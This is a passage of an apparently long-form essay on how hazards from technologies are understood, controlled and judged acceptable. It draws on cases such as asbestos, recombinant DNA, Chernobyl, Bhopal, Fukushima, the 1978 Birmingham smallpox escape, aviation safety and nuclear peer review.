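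Governments still acted much faster on CFCs than on asbestos. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning, whereas Britain's asbestos ban came 39 years after the South African study of mesothelioma. Understanding the causal mechanism helped, because it let scientists raise the alarm before anyone had measured any damage. It also helped that only a few large companies made CFCs and that some of them could expect to sell the substitutes.

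### Why understanding comes late

When a harm takes decades to appear, researchers can only study people who worked under older conditions, so defenders of the technology can say that conditions have improved. Murray made this point about asbestos in 1906, and others repeated it at a conference in 1964. Nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 to 40 years, and by then conditions had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

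The cost of waiting depends on how fast the technology spreads. Suppose its use doubles every D years, the harm takes L years to appear, and people need A more years to prove it and act. By then, use has grown by a factor of

2^((L + A)/D)

If use doubles every ten years, the harm takes 40 years to appear and people take five to respond, use grows by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23, before they act. If the harm appears in a month and people respond in a year, use grows by only about 8% at the same doubling rate. But if use doubles every three months, it grows about twentyfold in those 13 months, so even a harm that appears quickly can be discovered too late.

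Harm is also hard to notice when it adds to a disease that is already common. Mesothelioma is so rare that a doctor in the South African mining district found the cluster of cases striking. Lung cancer is common, mainly because of smoking, so cases caused by asbestos did not stand out. In one study, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five and smoking alone by ten, while the two together multiplied it by more than 50. German officials had accepted the link between asbestos and lung cancer in 1938, when lung cancer was much rarer.

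The people most likely to reveal the harm may also be missing. As a union adviser in the 1980s, Gee visited asbestos factories where workers pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party, which excluded those who had died. Deane had warned about this in 1898, writing that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive.

Companies that profit from a technology often control the evidence about it. Irving Selikoff, an American doctor, could not get an asbestos manufacturer's records, so he used a trade union's instead. He found asbestosis in 339 of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years of exposure. The asbestos company Turner Brothers made profits of almost £9 million in 1965, while the widows of its workers could get as little as £1 a week. If the company had had to pay for the illness it caused, it would have had more reason to look for that illness.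 But companies that question the evidence are not always insincere. Parson points out that scientists have genuine doubts about any newly proposed cause of harm, and outsiders cannot easily tell these doubts from arguments that people make to protect their income.

### Recombinant DNA, where precautions came first

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Other strains of this bacterium live in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

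In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, including inserting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria and giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead under precautions matched to its estimated risk.

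In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the Asilomar recommendations conditions of its grants. NIH required "physical containment", which ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks. Riskier experiments also required "biological containment", which meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. One such strain needed nutrients that it could not find in the human gut, and bile killed it. NIH prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

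Researchers then tested these fears. Volunteers swallowed the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it did not settle in their guts. Scientists gave mice live bacteria carrying the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, and the mice rarely or never became infected, although tiny amounts of the virus itself would have infected them. In 1977 biologists discovered that most animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium that picked up such a gene by accident could seldom use it. NIH loosened its rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

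Parson thinks the outcome could mean either that scientists assessed the risk responsibly or that they knew so little that they were gambling and got lucky. It would be hard to tell which from the absence of a disaster alone. But biologists also tested particular ways the bacteria might cause harm, and did so while the bacteria were still contained. These tests make luck a less plausible explanation for the outcome of the work NIH exempted, though they do not show that every possible experiment would have been safe.

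The pause caused little disruption because it came early. Only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and no industry had grown up around it. The scientists used this period, when change was still easy, to gain some of the knowledge that, on Collingridge's account, usually comes later. The main drawback was that some researchers had to delay their experiments or do them under rules that turned out to be stricter than necessary.

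### How often are early warnings false?

Historians tend to study warnings that came true, such as those about asbestos, so the historical record may make early warnings look more reliable than they are. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* covered only missed warnings. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable.

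For the agency's second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), used a search that Hansen and others had first reported in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). It had turned up 88 cases in which somebody claimed that regulators had overreacted. The researchers accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not real. Their full list breaks down like this:

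| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Regulation reduced one risk but could raise another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

One of the 28 real risks was damage to the ozone layer, which a book dismissed as late as 1994. The four false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, extra maize planted in anticipation of a crop disease, and a vaccination campaign against swine flu.

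The flu campaign did the most harm. In January 1976 a new flu virus, similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, made twelve American soldiers ill and killed one. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One government adviser suggested storing the vaccine until the virus spread, but others feared that distribution would then take too long. After about 40 million people had been vaccinated, officials noticed a rise in Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can paralyse or kill. It affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Officials suspended the campaign in December, and no epidemic of the new virus occurred.

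Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that they use questionable criteria and call many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm. Hansen and Tickner's definition also makes a false alarm hard to prove. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted in each, there would be 36 false alarms and 28 real risks. The definition excludes the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, because no regulator restricted the vaccine. But the fear that it caused autism was unfounded and led many British parents to leave their children unprotected.

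Hansen and Tickner's selection of cases is also a problem. They took most of them from a few books and articles that argued against particular health scares or regulations. Those writers presumably chose their most convincing examples, so it is significant that only four proved to be false alarms. But the writers also chose well-known controversies, so the list leaves out minor rules that nobody wrote about. It also leaves out the recombinant DNA rules, even though NIH later withdrew most of them. The agency's first volume is no more representative, because its editors picked missed warnings. Neither collection shows how often early warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner do show that many famous "false alarms" were not false.

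### When people can learn by using a technology

Since both errors happen, it helps to ask how bad each would be. As with medicines, people can reasonably learn about a technology by using it if they can undo their mistakes and any harm appears before many others have been exposed.

Patients soon breathe out an anaesthetic gas, but asbestos fibres stay in the lungs, and asbestos insulation stays in buildings. Gee and Greenberg describe a surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47 because, as a student and trainee between 1966 and 1973, he had used hospital tunnels with damaged pipe insulation. The insulation may have dated from long before anyone linked asbestos to mesothelioma.

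Giving up a hazardous technology also requires an alternative. The European Environment Agency describes asbestos and CFCs as technological "monopolies" and recommends more diverse ways of meeting the same needs. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* called asbestos "often irreplaceable" and said it would be ludicrous to ban it in all circumstances. Yet many American oil refineries had used mineral wool insulation since the 1940s. A ban seems much less drastic if engineers have kept a substitute in use.

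People can often slow a technology's spread deliberately. By the rule of three, ruling out one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 vaccinated people. Officials in 1976 could have vaccinated that many, waited two months and then decided whether to continue. But if a deadly epidemic had been on its way, the wait might have led to many more deaths than the side effect did. A slow start is easier to justify when the benefit isn't urgent, as with most new building materials or spray cans.

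People cannot learn about some harms by using the technology. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that the best reason for precaution against rare catastrophes is that people cannot learn from experience, rather than that they are uncertain. Anything that reproduces by itself may belong in this group, and some biologists have said so about "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. For such hazards, people need contained experiments, like those biologists ran after Asilomar, causal understanding, or a sound bounding argument. If they have none of these, they should wait, unless waiting is more dangerous.

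## What it takes to control a hazard, and how control fails

Knowing which conditions make a hazard harmful is useful only if someone can prevent them. More than two years before the Chernobyl disaster, Soviet engineers found that the reactor's shutdown rods could briefly speed up the reaction they were meant to stop. The company behind the Bhopal plant knew what would happen if water got into its storage tanks, but in both cases this knowledge didn't prevent the disaster.

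### The parts of a control loop

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called for explanations of accidents that do more than assign blame and that cover organisations as well as machines. She thinks of a safe system as one that people keep within limits, or "constraints". *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes her view that accidents result from "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints on safety-related behavior".

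A hot-water tank with an electric heater shows what such control involves. The limit is that the water must not boil. A thermometer acts as the sensor, and a controller compares its reading with the limit. The controller also needs a model of the process, which here is very simple: if the power goes off, the water stops getting hotter. An actuator, in this case a switch, cuts the power. Each part can let the tank boil:

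- The installer sets the limit for sea level, but the house is in the mountains, where water boils at a lower temperature.
- The sensor sits at the bottom of the tank, where the water is coolest.
- The householder connects a solar panel, so the water goes on heating after the power is off and the controller's model is wrong.
- The switch sticks.

Only the sticking switch is a broken part. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out that older methods of hazard analysis work best when a broken part causes the accident. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* likewise argues that most safety-engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on an incomplete list of causes.

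The loop also has to be fast enough. The time to sense a problem, decide what to do and act on it must add up to less than the time left before harm occurs. Suppose the dangerous quantity doubles every D seconds, and the alarm sounds when it is 1/M of the harmful level. The time left is then

T = D × log₂ M

If an alarm sounds when a quantity reaches one eighth of its harmful level, three doublings remain before it does harm. That takes three minutes if the quantity doubles every minute, but only 0.3 seconds if it doubles every tenth of a second. Delayed neutrons gave Fermi's team minutes to respond, so control rods that took two seconds to insert were easily fast enough.

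Leveson applies the same idea to the people who oversee the machine. A regulator tries to keep a company within limits, using inspections as its sensor and fines or closure as its actuator. A regulator that reads only what the company sends has a poor sensor.

To control a hazard, whoever has to act must know how the process behaves. The barriers must be in service and big enough, and they must not all share a weakness. These conditions must hold for as long as the hazard exists.

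### Chernobyl: what the operators had not been told

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Its staff were testing whether the slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running after a power cut.

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type in which graphite slows the neutrons and water carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons, but it absorbs fewer when it boils into steam, so the reaction can speed up and boil still more water. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report for the International Atomic Energy Agency, the design documents wrongly stated that steam would slow the reaction. Calculations after the accident showed that, with the usual mix of new and used fuel, losing all the water would raise reactivity by four to five times the delayed-neutron fraction. An increase equal to that fraction is enough to make a critical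 reactor prompt critical.

The control rods had a flaw too. Each absorbing rod had a length of graphite hanging below it. With the rod fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out that water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

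How much this mattered depended on the "reactivity margin", roughly the amount of absorber still in the core, measured in control rods. An emergency shutdown cut the reaction strongly when the margin was about 30 rods, but with a margin of 7 it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds. The operating rules required a margin of at least 15, but World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* puts it at 8 shortly before the test began.

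Physicists had discovered the flaw in the rods in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and reactor 4 at Chernobyl. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised changes, including limits on how many rods operators could withdraw completely. He never imposed them. The IAEA reports a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The designers knew enough to fix the rods, though a Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA reprinted, thought they had not realised how badly a shutdown would go at very low margins.

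The operators knew the rule about 15 rods but not the main reason for it. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, wrote in *How it was* that staff thought the rule was there to help them keep the power even across the core. He had a motive to say this, because a Soviet court had sent him to prison for his part in the accident, but the IAEA reached the same conclusion. The operators also could not easily see the margin, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. At low power they could not use the detectors inside the core and had to rely mainly on "experience and intuition".

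On the night, the power fell far below the planned level. The operators raised it to 200 megawatts by withdrawing most of the control rods, decided on the spot to run the test at that level instead of at 700, and then triggered a shutdown. Seconds later the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The IAEA says that nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but that inserting the rods for the shutdown was probably decisive.

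In 1986 the IAEA's experts accepted a Soviet account that blamed the operators and left out the flaw in the rods. By 1992 they had found that several of the supposed violations, such as running the reactor below 700 megawatts, broke no rule. They still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", and changing a test halfway through was reckless whatever the staff had been told. But operators who knew that the emergency button might speed up the reaction would have had a much better reason to stop.

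Builders can also make the operator's knowledge matter less. After the accident, Soviet engineers developed an emergency system that inserts its rods within 2.5 seconds. Passengers can safely use a lift without knowing how its brake works, because the brake grips no matter what they do. If a machine can become dangerous unless its operator acts correctly, the operator has to understand the reasons for those actions.

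### Bhopal: barriers that were off or too small

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC) escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The gas killed more than 2,000 people within days by the lowest official count, and thousands more died later.

Water had entered a storage tank and reacted with the MIC. The reaction gives off heat and gas, and it speeds up as the liquid warms. Union Carbide's manuals told staff to keep MIC cold and free of water. Three months earlier, company engineers had warned that a reaction like this could run away at a similar plant in West Virginia. The plant in Bhopal had several safeguards against such an accident:

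| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC near 0 °C, so that any reaction would be slow | Off for months |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction | Useless, because the uncooled tank was always above the alarm level |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby, and far too small for the flow |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Out of service, with a section of pipe missing |
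| Water sprays | Wash gas out of the air | Working, but the jets reached about half the height of the vent |

Union Carbide maintained that an employee had put the water in deliberately, while others blamed workers who were washing out pipes. Which account is true matters for deciding who was guilty, but the safeguards should have dealt with water from either source.

Some of these barriers would have helped if staff had left them on. With the refrigeration running, the reaction would have started much more slowly, giving people more time to respond. Others would have been inadequate even in full working order, because their designers had planned for much smaller leaks. An inspector can see whether a barrier is on, but judging whether it is big enough requires working out how bad an accident could be.

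Time out of service can easily matter more than the reliability of the equipment. Suppose a scrubber fails once in 100 demands when it is on, but staff turn it off for one month a year. The chance that it will fail when needed is

1/12 + (11/12 × 0.01) ≈ 0.093

or about 1 in 11. The plant in Bhopal was losing money, and its managers had cut staff and maintenance. A safeguard that nobody has ever needed is a tempting thing to save money on, and managers under that sort of pressure may turn off several at once.

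### Common causes, and the flood at Fukushima

Engineers protect against the failure of one barrier by adding others. If each of three barriers fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. But suppose that 10% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all of them, such as a fire or a mistake in maintenance. The chance of that common-cause failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The barriers can also fail separately, each with a probability of 0.009, so the total is

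0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.0010007

or about 1 in 1,000. A common-cause share of one tenth has made the system a thousand times less safe. The table gives the chance that every barrier fails:

| Common-cause share | Two barriers | Three barriers | Four barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

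If 10% of barrier failures come from a shared cause, a fourth barrier makes almost no difference. The builders would do far better to look for what the first three have in common. Engineers often assume a share of about 10% for identical devices when they lack better data, so the figure is not especially pessimistic.

*Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous essay on a history of nuclear risk, describes a common-cause failure that began with a candle. In March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing air leaks with foam rubber and using a candle flame to find the draughts. The foam caught fire in a room containing the control cables for two reactors. Lights on the emergency cooling control panel began to flicker at random, and smoke came out from under the panel.

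At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, flooding was the common cause of failure. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's connection to the electricity grid. The reactors shut down as designed, but their fuel kept producing heat, and the pumps that cooled it needed power. Emergency diesel generators started up, but less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high came over the sea wall and disabled twelve of the plant's thirteen generators, many of which were in basements.

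If the generators' failures had been independent, each with a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of losing at least twelve would have been around 1 in 10²³. The one that survived was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground. It kept reactors 5 and 6 from overheating, while reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted down.

The flood also disabled the batteries and switchgear, so the operators lost many of their gauges as well as their pumps. For days nobody knew whether water still covered the used fuel in a pool above reactor 4. On 16 March a helicopter crew saw that it did. Water from elsewhere in the building had happened to run into the pool and kept the fuel covered.

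The plant's owner, TEPCO, had a warning before the disaster and had considered building higher walls, but decided against it, partly for fear that visible new defences would make the public think nuclear power was unsafe. More generally, though, engineers estimate the share of failures with a common cause from past data, which provide little information about causes that have not yet occurred. Using different kinds of equipment in different places protects against some causes that nobody has thought of, but it costs more and gives staff more types to maintain.

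### The Birmingham smallpox escape: control that did not last

By 1978 smallpox was one of the best understood diseases. Doctors knew how it spread, and vaccination had eliminated it from nature. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977. The following August, Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a laboratory that kept the virus at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox. She died on 11 September. Her mother also caught the disease but recovered.

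Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, was an international authority on pox viruses. According to the *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (Shooter, 1980), Bedson gave yearly vaccinations to the people who worked with the viruses and vaccinated everyone else in his department every two years. But nobody offered vaccination to people in other departments. Parker's last vaccination had been in 1966, and full protection lasts only about two years.

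The laboratory was also doing much more work than before. The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted fewer places to hold the virus, and the Birmingham laboratory was to stop its smallpox research by the end of 1978. Staff estimated that their work with the virus had tripled by March 1977. In May 1978 Bedson obtained 22 more strains, and the pace may then have risen up to tenfold as the team hurried to finish. Shooter found that Bedson had become too busy to supervise much of this work, and that staff did not always follow the written safety rules.

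Government advisers had approved the laboratory in 1976, before most of this increase. Bedson belonged to the advisory group, as did four of the people who later investigated the escape. WHO inspectors visited in May 1978 and were worried by what they saw, but let the work continue.

Nobody has established that the rush caused Parker's death. The university disputed much of Shooter's report and was prosecuted, but magistrates dismissed the case, and how the virus reached her is still unknown. The evidence that control failed is the escape itself, which few people doubt, and the earlier escapes. In 1973 an escape from a London laboratory led to two deaths. In 1966 an outbreak infected 73 people in the West Midlands, and the first of them was probably a photographer in the same department as Parker.

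Even a small annual risk adds up. If each laboratory has a 1% chance of an escape in a year, the chance of at least one escape in N laboratory-years is

1 − 0.99ᴺ

Over twenty years, that risk is 87% for ten laboratories and 33% for two. Closing laboratories, as WHO was doing, reduces the risk even if the remaining ones are no more careful. Only two laboratories now officially hold the virus.

Health officials regained control, although no doctor suspected smallpox until 13 days after Parker's first symptoms. They then traced and vaccinated hundreds of people, and nobody except her mother caught the disease. They could do this because a vaccine existed and smallpox spreads fairly slowly. The same lapse with a faster-spreading virus and no vaccine could have started an epidemic.

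### Perrow's normal accidents

All four disasters look avoidable in hindsight. Somebody could have lengthened the control rods, turned on the refrigeration, moved the generators or vaccinated the photographer. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought this view of accidents was misleading. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however competent their operators are.

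Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain the two properties he had in mind. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly affects the others, which leaves little time or slack to correct problems. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a mix-up over one course rarely harms the rest. In a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine into a problem that operators do not recognise until it is too late.

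In Perrow's view, extra safety devices do not solve this, because they make the system more complex. The Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan contained a piece of zirconium as an additional safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be catastrophic.

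If Perrow is right, better understanding cannot make control reliable, because nobody can foresee all the combinations. Dulac and colleagues accept much of his diagnosis but reject his conclusion. They say he considered only one remedy, adding backups, when engineers can also use less dangerous materials, remove unnecessary connections or slow the process down. Engineers can also limit the harm from an accident without foreseeing its cause, for example by equipping a ship with lifeboats.

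### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers, including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Karl Weick, studied organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would predict. They looked at American air traffic control, electricity grids and aircraft carriers, which they called "high-reliability organisations". They attributed the good records to leaders treating safety and performance as equally important, staff on the spot being allowed to act without waiting for orders, everyone learning from near misses, and plenty of backups.

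Dulac and colleagues object that these organisations are not the kind Perrow was talking about. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can call off flying in bad weather. The researchers who studied these organisations wrote that they made decisions with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". If so, we can learn little from their success about how to run something its operators do not fully understand, such as the space shuttle.

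A study that chooses organisations for their good records would also miss any that had the same habits and still had disasters. No safety record can count against Perrow's theory if his defenders may call a system "loosely coupled" whenever it turns out to be safe. A fair test needs a system that Perrow classified before anyone knew its record.

### The record of commercial aviation

Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled in 1984. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that, worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a plane between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, it was one in 13.7 million, so the risk had fallen by a factor of about 39. Aircraft became more complex over the same period, with far more software.

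Accidents did not stop, however. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million, with 244 deaths on board. In 2025, two crashes alone, in Washington in January and Ahmedabad in June, killed 305 people aboard airliners, although one bad year does not reverse a fifty-year trend.

Aviation is complex and tightly coupled, yet it has become very safe, which contradicts the pessimistic reading of Perrow that such a technology cannot. But this is consistent with his claim that accidents will keep happening. How much that claim matters depends on how bad one accident can be. The public accepts airlines that have a few fatal crashes a year, but the same reliability would be far too low if a single accident could destroy a city.

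Airlines got there by learning from thousands of accidents and far more near misses, and each accident left the rest of the industry intact to apply the lesson. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. New software had pushed the planes' noses down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, most for at least 20 months. The industry had repeated part of Chernobyl's mistake, and it found out why and corrected it, but only after the second crash.

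The Washington collision, between a passenger jet and an army helicopter, shows how a system can lose the safety margin it depends on. At one point, the helicopter route and the jets' path to the runway could be as little as 75 feet apart in height. Investigators found records of 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within a nautical mile of each other and less than 400 feet apart in height. Sensors had recorded these encounters, but nobody with the power to move the route had acted on the data.

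### Peer review in American nuclear power

Nuclear operators have few accidents to learn from, so they need to learn from each other's near misses. At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Believing the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio without causing damage, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

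Later in 1979 the American companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) so that they could inspect each other. Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant every two years or so, watch people work and grade the plant. The reports are confidential, but chief executives see how their plants compare, and insurers take the grades into account. The companies had a strong reason to take part, because another meltdown at any plant might have turned the public against all of them.

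David Victor, who studies public policy and sits on an INPO advisory board, argued in the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that INPO had made plants safer and more profitable, and he recommended it as a model for AI companies. He thinks it works partly because the industry supplies the best experts. He also thinks that review by people who do not know what to look for can be worse than no review.

American plants have improved, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. *Your Book Review* reports that the rate of minor nuclear accidents and faults fell by more than a factor of four after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and credits probabilistic risk assessment, a method of calculating how chains of small failures could lead to a large one. Government regulation also became much stricter in the same years, and INPO, risk assessment and regulation probably all helped.

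Equipment failures at Davis-Besse in June 1985 tested the new arrangements. Twelve pieces of equipment malfunctioned within about twenty minutes, several of them through common causes, and both the main and the backup supplies of water to the steam generators stopped. Again, a relief valve stuck open. This time two operators ran down to the locked basement rooms, opened the padlocks and restarted the pumps by hand, and the core was unharmed. Perrow had predicted this kind of sequence of faults. A few people saved the reactor because they knew the plant well and had enough time to reach the pumps.

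Peer reviewers have also missed problems, or found them and been unable to get them fixed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The plant closed in 1987 only when the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the coolant. The damage had been developing for years, but neither INPO nor the government's inspectors had caught it.

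No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, over roughly 4,500 reactor-years. By the rule of three, this excludes only meltdown rates above about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year. With about 94 reactors running, a meltdown every 16 years would still be just consistent with the record. The record is encouraging, but the main evidence that plants are safer has to come from the decline in smaller faults.

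After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world set up a similar organisation, and TEPCO was a member. Before 2011 the organisation's reviewers concentrated on how well staff ran a plant and gave much less attention to whether the plant could withstand a large wave.

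## Whether a controlled hazard is acceptable to those exposed

Even if a company understands a hazard, can predict how it will behave and keeps it within limits, people living nearby may still have good reason to refuse it. Whether they have good reason depends on the last two premises, Small residual risk and Entitlement. Since the 1960s, engineers and psychologists have studied how much risk people tolerate, partly hoping to learn how much is acceptable.

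### Voluntary and involuntary risks

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to derive an acceptable level of risk from accident statistics. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he argued that society had reached acceptable balances between benefits and deaths through trial, error and correction. If so, the number of deaths people put up with from existing technologies shows how many they would find acceptable from a new one.

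For each activity, Starr estimated the chance of death per hour of exposure. He measured the benefit in money, using what people spent on voluntary activities, such as skiing, and what they gained from involuntary ones they could hardly avoid, such as the electricity supply. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit went with about eight times the risk. Other researchers later found that this relationship between risk and benefit changed a good deal when they handled the data differently.

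Starr applied his method to nuclear power, using deaths from conventional electricity as the benchmark. He put these at about four a year for each million-kilowatt power station. But people who live with four deaths a year may not know about them, or may have no other way to light their homes. In the year Starr published, Britain set its limit on asbestos dust without taking account of cancer. Most asbestos workers stayed in their jobs, but this shows little about what they would have accepted if someone had told them about the danger.

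Averages can also hide who bears a risk, as the British figure for gas deaths did. Starr found that, for the American population as a whole, the risk of dying in the Vietnam War was not very different from the risk of dying of disease. For men of military age, the risk from the war was about ten times their normal death rate.

### Asking people which risks are acceptable

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked 76 people directly about the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Some rated the benefits to society and others rated the risk of death. Everyone then judged whether each risk was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change.

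Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, report the 1978 results alongside their own repeat of the study. In 1978, half of the judgements were that a technology should be safer, and only 40% were that its risk was about right. People saw hardly any connection between how risky a technology was and how much good it did. They allowed somewhat more risk where they saw more benefit, though the correlation was only 0.31 in one group and 0.42 in the other.

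Participants also rated each risk on nine scales, including how well science understood it, how well the people exposed understood it, and how far those people could protect themselves by skill or care. None of these three ratings went with lower perceived risk. The correlation with control was close to zero, and greater knowledge among the people exposed went weakly with higher perceived risk. The ratings that correlated with perceived risk were how much people dreaded the hazard and how likely an accident was to kill.

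Fox-Glassman and Weber put the same questions to 75 Americans online in 2013. The table gives some of their results. The last column shows how many times safer people thought each technology should be, and a figure below 1 means they thought it could be riskier.

| Technology | Perceived risk | Known to science (1 = precisely, 7 = not at all) | Personal control (1 = none, 7 = full) | Times safer it should be |
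|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 1.97 | 4.92 | 1.1 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.47 | 2.19 | 2.5 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 2.15 | 4.41 | 7.9 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 2.10 | 2.68 | 0.7 |
| Vaccinations | 20 | 2.68 | 3.71 | 1.6 |

Participants thought flying could be somewhat riskier and still be acceptable, even though passengers can do very little to prevent a crash. They wanted cars to be nearly eight times safer, although drivers have much more control than airline passengers. They rated handguns the most dangerous item on the list but also about safe enough, which probably reflects American opinion about guns more than a general rule about risk. Only 33 people rated the risks, so the individual figures are rough.

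The survey also asked about personal control, which is different from the kind of control in the argument from understanding. Airline passengers have no personal control over a flight, but pilots, engineers and regulators have a great deal. People who rate flying as both uncontrollable and acceptable may trust those who control it.

### Dread, knowledge and the feeling of control

The nine scales overlap so much that two factors account for most of the differences between technologies. In later work, including Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, the psychologists called these factors "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Dread risk combines lack of control, deaths in large numbers, and an unfair distribution of benefits and risks. Unknown risk covers harms that are new, delayed, invisible, or little understood by science or the people exposed.

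Dread generally explains people's desire for strict regulation of a hazard better than unfamiliarity does. If so, builders who announce that they understand a technology are addressing the less important factor. In 1978, for example, nuclear power was an extreme case on both factors, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 technologies on unknown risk. Participants still gave it the highest dread rating and thought it more dangerous than any of the others except handguns.

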